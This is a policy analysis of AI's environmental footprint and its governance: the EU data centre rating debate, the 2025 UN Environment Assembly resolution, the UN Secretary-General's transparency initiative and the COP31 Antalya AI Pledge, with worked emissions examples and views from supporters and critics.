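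CCIA also says that operators could improve their water grade by using more energy. The cooling example from the Santiago case supports this. On the draft scale, the evaporative design would get a B for energy and a G for water, while the dry design would get a C for energy and an A for water. Separate grades at least make the trade-off visible. The 2028 review may consider a single combined score, which would hide the trade-off.

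Cost was an early complaint too. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked the Commission to limit the first year's reporting to the indicators in the directive, citing legal uncertainty. The Commission let operators leave out some indicators in the first round if they could not measure them. The new scheme requires metering at each rack of servers, which could be expensive in older buildings. But the 5-megawatt site would spend about €3.4 million a year on electricity at €100 per megawatt-hour, so even €50,000 a year for reporting would add about 1.5%.

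CCIA also warns that the scheme could drive investment out of the EU, but it gives no evidence. Schmidt and Joyner put expected investment in European data centres at €176 billion over five years, and a label without limits seems unlikely to reduce that figure by much. Strict limits might, because companies can train models almost anywhere.

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and it seems reluctant to add conditions. In December 2025 it proposed faster environmental assessments for large projects, with public consultation capped at 90 days. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked draft in late November.

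## What governments have agreed at the United Nations: the 2025 resolution and the Antalya AI Pledge

On 12 December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly adopted the first UN resolution on AI and the environment. To reach agreement, governments took out references to AI's energy use, water use and life cycle. In November 2026 the hosts of COP31, that year's UN climate summit, launched the Antalya AI Pledge, which covers all three. But the pledge creates no obligations and applies only to those who sign it. Neither text commits anyone to consulting the people who live near a data centre.

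### What an Assembly resolution can lead to

All 193 UN member states belong to the UN Environment Assembly, which meets in Nairobi and sets the work of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the agency behind the methane alerts. In *UNEA-7*, written for the campaign group ECOS before the session, Waite, Grace and colleagues (2025) explained that the Assembly's resolutions are not legally binding and that governments adopt them by consensus. A few determined countries can therefore get wording removed.

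A resolution can still lead to treaty talks or a new scientific body. In 2022 the Assembly opened talks on a binding treaty against plastic pollution and began the process that created a scientific panel on chemicals and waste. But the plastics talks stalled in August 2025, when fossil fuel producers blocked limits on plastic production.

Minerals are a closer parallel, since AI hardware depends on them. Nikitin and Solntsev note in *Negotiations through the Eyes of Experts* that the Assembly has passed minerals resolutions at four sessions in a row. The 2025 resolution provides only for more dialogue, and governments specified in it that it would not open a new negotiating track, according to the Council of the European Union's *Assessment of UNEA-7*. A first resolution on AI was unlikely to go much further.

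### How Kenya's draft changed

In October 2025, Kenya presented its draft, "Safe, Responsible, and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and Planet". Philip Thigo, the country's technology envoy, wanted AI to have a smaller footprint and to speed up work on climate, biodiversity and pollution, according to Capital FM's *Kenya leads global push for safe, sustainable AI*. UNEP staff had prepared a technical paper as scientific groundwork. Waite and colleagues hoped the resolution would turn governments' attention from competing over AI to questions such as how much AI people need.

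During two weeks of negotiations in December, delegates argued over text encouraging water efficiency and other ways to reduce AI's water and energy use, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). Many called the wording "overly prescriptive" and wanted more work on it so that it would not become outdated. Others answered that AI's effects on water and energy are already well documented. A separate small group tried to agree on a paragraph about standards and policies for AI's "end-to-end environmental sustainability".

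The sharpest dispute with named sides was over the draft's request that UNEP study the benefits, risks and impacts of AI "systems across their lifecycle". That life cycle runs from mining the metals for chips, through chip making, construction, training and everyday use, to scrapping the servers. Press reports based on annotated drafts say that Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the European Union supported the life cycle wording, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted it deleted.

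The complaint about prescriptive wording is partly justified for the efficiency text, because cooling technology is changing quickly and a resolution that praised water-saving cooling could encourage designs that use more electricity. The complaint doesn't apply to the life-cycle wording, because requesting a study doesn't prescribe anything.

Nikitin and Solntsev give two general reasons for the session's weak texts. Developing countries often block calls for national action when they think they can't carry it out without outside money, and other governments don't want UNEP to coordinate work that belongs to another body. The first reason doesn't fit Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates well, since both are rich. Their oil and gas sales and heavy investment in data centres may be a simpler explanation. Nikitin and Solntsev work with a Russian research centre, and Nikitin used to work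 in Russia's Presidential Executive Office. Their account of the AI resolution does not mention Russia's objection.

Disagreement over funding nearly prevented a deal on the text. By 10 December, Saudi Arabia and Iran were insisting that funds should flow mainly from developed to developing countries, while the United Kingdom and the EU wanted them to come from all sources. Kenya argued that most data centres are in rich countries and that Africa lacks the money and expertise to build its own AI systems. The sums can be small; for example, Sierra Leone is seeking almost $7 million in its climate plan, partly from donors, to build an AI system for forecasting weather and climate.

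Delegates settled the text on 11 December, according to UNEP's *Draft resolutions and decisions clustering* (2025), and the Assembly adopted it the next day.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP's study | Benefits, risks and impacts across AI's life cycle | Benefits, risks and impacts of AI |
| Energy and water | References to AI's consumption, and text encouraging water efficiency | Removed |
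| Action by governments | Standards, norms or policies for "end-to-end" sustainability | General encouragement to use AI's benefits and minimise its impacts |
| Money | Dispute over whether developed countries should pay | Partnerships and more investment, including from companies and philanthropists |

The final text also encourages governments to improve environmental data and make it easier to get, and to support public data systems in developing countries. This could be useful because most countries lack the kind of data that made Open Climate Fix's British solar forecast possible.

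Austin, in *Kenya and Africa Forge Historic Milestone at UNEA-7*, describes the resolution as putting AI's use of energy, water, minerals and land firmly on the international agenda. Kenya wanted that, but the adopted resolution fell short of it. Faith Munyalo, Kenya's contact point on AI, was more measured, calling the adoption an important first step and saying later talks would have to deal with the "blind spots".

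### How much the deletions matter

UNEP's mandate to look at AI's "benefits, risks, and impacts" is still broad enough for it to study the whole life cycle. A study of running data centres alone would miss the emissions from making the equipment, which are a substantial share of digital technology's total.

Kenya lost wording that later negotiators could have built on. UN negotiators often defend a phrase by showing that governments have accepted it before, as supporters of youth participation did at the same session when they pointed to language the General Assembly had already agreed. Anyone who wants a stronger AI resolution next time will have no such phrase about energy, water or the life cycle. But Nikitin and Solntsev report that some governments now reject wording they accepted only a few years ago, so the precedent would have been less useful than it once was.

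The EU and Armenia co-sponsored the resolution. In the Council of the European Union's *Seventh session of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA-7)* (2025), officials admit that the adopted version was "less ambitious than the one proposed" but say it gives UNEP a clear mandate. Their later assessment adds that the EU secured some important references in the preamble, but the published copy omits what they were. The EU was also asking for more openness abroad than it practises at home, where its regulation keeps the energy and water figures of individual data centres confidential.

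The United States rejected the session's outcomes and dismissed UNEP's climate work as "climate change theatre". According to Nikitin and Solntsev, no other country supported that position.

### What UNEP now has to do

The resolution gives UNEP three tasks, all "subject to the availability of resources":

1. Use AI in its own work and in its support for environmental treaties, with human oversight.
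2. Study AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts, and publish an information report.
3. Help governments and others to share experience of sustainable AI, on a voluntary basis.

UNEP was already doing the first of these. In its methane system, three analysts must approve each plume before an alert goes out, which is a good model of human oversight. The condition about resources matters more for the other two because development finance fell sharply in 2025.

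The study is the most important task. Nikitin and Solntsev expect it to be the basis for any further action by the Assembly, which next meets from 6 to 10 December 2027. Governments have urged each other to submit draft resolutions at least ten weeks before the session, so a country that wants to use the findings in a draft would need them by late September 2027.

The study also has to fill the gap that the deletions left. Governments will find it harder to keep energy and water out of the next resolution if the study includes figures on both than if it deals mainly with useful applications.

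### The Secretary-General's call to companies

In a speech in London on 23 June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative and asked AI companies to measure and publish their carbon, water and land use. He also asked them, as he had in 2025, to commit to running all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs*, linked the speech to the UN University's report on AI's footprint, published at the same time.

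"If AI is to help build a better future, it must be honest," Guterres said, referring to its current environmental impact. He warned that by 2030 data centres could use more power than all but five countries. This is consistent with the IEA's projection of 950 TWh, close to Japan's consumption.

The initiative is a request that the UN has no power to enforce. The Straits Times' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026), a Reuters report of the launch, names no company that agreed. Google and Mistral AI have shown that companies can publish such figures, but both left a lot out. An annual total for each company, including location-based emissions and indirect water use, would be far more useful than more per-prompt figures.

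The renewable energy target is much harder to meet. The IEA expects renewables to supply about half of the extra electricity that data centres will need by 2030. Their consumption is due to grow by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030, so more than 200 TWh would come from other sources, including the on-site gas plants that developers plan in the United States.

Companies could also meet the target on paper by buying certificates. At €1 per megawatt-hour, the price in the earlier European example, certificates for all 950 TWh would cost about €950 million a year. The price would rise if every operator bought at once, but even several times that sum would be small next to what the industry spends on chips. The purchases would not close any gas turbines. A commitment to run on renewables therefore means little until someone defines it, and the strictest definition would require new clean power on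 the same grid and in the same hours as the electricity use.

### Where the Antalya pledge came from

The pledge grew out of the Declaration on Green Digital Action, which covers digital technology in general and was launched by the hosts of COP29 in Baku on 16 November 2024. COP30 in Brazil added a programme on climate technology in 2025. The Turkish hosts of COP31 released the pledge's text in late October 2026 and launched it in Antalya on 16 November. Their partner was the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

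COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* doesn't need the agreement of every country, because it is not a decision of the climate summit. Companies, cities, universities and campaign groups can sign it as well as governments. This is probably why the text could keep the wording that governments had removed in Nairobi. Signatories note AI's growing demand for electricity, water, land and critical materials, and the need to manage AI sustainably across its life cycle. They also cite the Nairobi resolution. Türkiye's role is slightly surprising because, according to press reports from Nairobi, it pushed alongside Saudi Arabia for weaker wording on climate change.

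### What signatories promise

The pledge has four actions, each followed by examples.

| Action | Examples in the text |
|---|---|
| Power and build AI infrastructure sustainably | A larger share of zero- and low-emission energy, efficient cooling, better use of energy and water, "appropriately" dividing the cost of grid upgrades |
| Design, manage or buy AI responsibly across its life cycle | Following recognised standards, reusing and recycling hardware |
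| Support assessment and reporting of AI's environmental impacts | Building the capacity to measure them, sharing data where national law allows |
| Strengthen support for AI that helps with climate action | Money, computing, data and training, particularly for developing countries |

Every list follows the phrase "for example by", so no signatory has to take any particular step listed. Under another clause, the objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations". Signatories will carry them out according to their national circumstances and law, including law on data sharing and disclosure. A European government could therefore sign and leave the EU's confidentiality clause unchanged.

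The pledge is also weaker than what Guterres asked for. He called for renewable energy by 2030. The pledge omits that deadline and refers to "zero- and low-emission energy", which includes nuclear power and might include gas plants that capture some of their carbon. There are decent arguments for counting nuclear power, which emits little and runs day and night, but the four actions don't define "low-emission".

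An optional annex for governments is more specific. They can tick any of these commitments, among others:

- ask AI providers for data on energy use and environmental impact;
- publish a national inventory of the energy use and emissions of digital technology, adding AI over time;
- require AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy;
- adopt guidelines or purchasing rules for data centres and hardware;
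- train people to build sustainable AI.

Most of these include the word "progressively", and none has a date. The third would change the most, because a government that chose it and followed through would have to write a binding rule. The inventory may be the most realistic. Nobody can now say how much of a country's electricity goes to AI, and a government can start counting without a dispute over limits. The first is weaker than existing EU law, which requires large data centres to report, while the annex only has governments ask them to.

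### Why a larger share of clean energy may not cut emissions

The first action encourages a larger share of clean energy, not lower emissions. Because AI is growing so fast, a company can raise its clean share without cutting its emissions. Suppose a company doubles its electricity use in five years while its clean share rises from 60% to 75%, and the rest comes from power stations that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If clean electricity is counted as emitting nothing, the company's emissions from electricity would rise by 25%.

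| | Now | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 10 TWh | 20 TWh |
| Share from zero- and low-emission sources | 60% | 75% |
| Electricity from other sources | 4 TWh | 5 TWh |
| Emissions | 1.6 million tonnes | 2.0 million tonnes |

The company could fairly report progress under the pledge, even though its emissions rose by a quarter. It would need a clean share of 80% to hold emissions steady.

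The same arithmetic applies to the whole industry. If data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, the share from other sources has to fall by almost half just to keep the amount from those sources constant.

### The measurement guideline

The pledge depends on an agreed way of measuring AI's footprint, and it relies on existing standards instead of setting new rules. One standard it cites is L.1801, a guideline that ITU published in February 2026. ITU (2026) calls it the first international guideline for measuring AI's full environmental footprint and says it will support the pledge.

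Google and Mistral AI counted emissions and water use by different rules, so buyers and governments cannot use their figures to compare models.

A common method would help only if it set those rules for every company. If each company could choose its own rules and disclose its choice, the figures would be transparent but still hard to compare. Even a strict method would not produce any data by itself, because both the guideline and the pledge are voluntary.

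Who writes the standards also matters. The pledge refers repeatedly to "consensus-based multistakeholder standards", which means that companies help to write the rules they will report under. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations belong to ITU. Engineers at these companies know best how data centres work, so leaving them out would be a mistake. But the EU's confidentiality clause closely matches a text that Microsoft and an industry group proposed, which is a reason to check what companies ask for.

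### Yearly stocktaking and the signatories

Signatories will review their progress at each climate summit from COP32 in 2027 until 2030. ITU will bring them together through its Green Digital Action initiative, with help from UN climate technology bodies.

ITU said that this tracking would ensure "accountability and momentum", but the pledge only invites signatories to take stock of "collective progress" and to "showcase" what they have done. It provides no check on any individual signatory. For example, two companies might each use 10 TWh a year, half of it clean. If one raised its clean share to 90% and the other let its share fall to 30%, their collective share would rise from 50% to 60%, and the review would show progress despite the second company's decline.

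The NewClimate Institute could check progress on the Global Methane Pledge because that pledge set a numerical target. A similar check of the Antalya pledge isn't possible because it sets no target for energy, emissions or water.

ITU described an initial coalition of governments, companies, research institutions and campaign groups, but its launch announcement did not list them. Who signs matters more than how many sign, because if the largest AI companies stay out, most of the footprint the signatories promise to manage will belong to non-signatories.

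### Supporters and critics

Murat Kurum, the president of COP31, presented the pledge as a practical way to make industry and technology part of the climate solution. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads ITU, said it would bring about "sustainable, accountable AI innovation", especially for the countries most vulnerable to climate change. The strongest argument for the pledge is that it could start quickly. Governments in Nairobi took two weeks to agree on a text without the word "water", while willing signatories can start acting on the pledge's stronger wording now. Companies that measure their footprint together may also find it easier to accept binding rules later.

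Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, agreed with the pledge's direction but criticised nearly everything else about it. *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) sets out what the institute wants instead.

| What the World Resources Institute wants | What the pledge offers |
|---|---|
| Data centres running on clean energy | A larger share, as an example |
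| Mandatory disclosure of energy and water use | Support for reporting, and an option for governments to ask for data |
| Companies paying for their own grid upgrades | "Appropriately allocating" the costs |
| A say for local communities from the start | Nothing |
| Safeguards for water and air quality | Water efficiency, as an example, and nothing on air |

Tachovsky's point about water is right even though the pledge mentions water efficiency. The harm a data centre does depends on its size and water source as well as its efficiency, so a large, very efficient one can still drain a depleted aquifer. A safeguard would have to limit how much water a site takes from a particular source. Tachovsky welcomed the support for developing countries, provided that someone pays for it, and saw the first stocktake at COP32 as a chance to add real accountability.

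In *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026), the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels called for an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe and announced protests in many European countries on 6 and 7 November. The group argues that resources are already scarce, that the world needs to use less energy, and that people are struggling with a fossil fuel crisis and high living costs.

Unlike the pledge, a moratorium would hold demand down while governments write rules. It would suit places such as Ireland, where data centres already use about a fifth of the electricity. A Europe-wide moratorium is harder to defend, because some projects would go elsewhere. A 100-megawatt site that uses 0.88 TWh a year would emit about 50,000 tonnes a year on a grid like the one that powered the training of BLOOM, at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 376,000 on a grid like GPT-3's, at 429 grams. If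 a moratorium moved the site from the first grid to the second, its emissions would rise more than sevenfold. But some projects would never be built, and some European grids are also dirty, so total emissions could rise or fall. Pausing approvals only where the grid or the water supply is under strain would avoid most of this problem.

### Where rights appear

The General Assembly recognised the right to a healthy environment in 2022, and the United Nations linked its May 2026 climate resolution to that vote. The AI texts mention rights much less. In Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the Nairobi resolution, the closest reference to a right is to privacy and data protection, which concern people's data and not their water or air. The body of the Antalya pledge doesn't mention human rights, affected communities or public participation, though a footnote recalls UNESCO's 2021 recommendation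 on the ethics of AI, which starts from human rights.

At the same session in Nairobi, governments did call for the "meaningful participation" of Indigenous peoples and local communities in work to protect glaciers. But some of them resist language on participation. In the talks on young people's role in environmental policy, several countries threatened to reject the whole resolution unless the others deleted the word "decision-making". Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the others gave in, and the final text refers only to participation in environmental "matters and processes".

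Because of this omission, Google could have signed the pledge and, without breaking it, still applied for its data centre in Santiago, Chile, through the short form of assessment, which gives residents ten working days to request a consultation. xAI could sign it, buy power from a new solar farm, report a larger clean share and keep its turbines running in Southaven, Mississippi, also without breaking the pledge.

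There was little reason to leave a clause on public participation out of the pledge's annex, where every commitment is optional and a government that disliked the clause could leave the box empty. A defender of the pledge could reasonably argue for keeping it out of the four main actions, because the pledge is a climate text, governments decide at home where data centres go, and the clause might have put off signatories. Many governments already have this duty under the Aarhus Convention, whose rules on early public participation are close to what the World Resources Institute asked for.

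The UN's human rights experts have given rights more attention than its environmental negotiators have. The special rapporteur on climate change, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies, collected evidence on technologies in 2026. Mantilla and Camacho's submission included the disputes over data centres' water figures in Uruguay and Mexico. A rapporteur can only make recommendations, but lawyers can cite them in court. Governments that have joined the Escazú Agreement already have binding duties on information and participation, and a judge could use the recommendations to interpret those duties.
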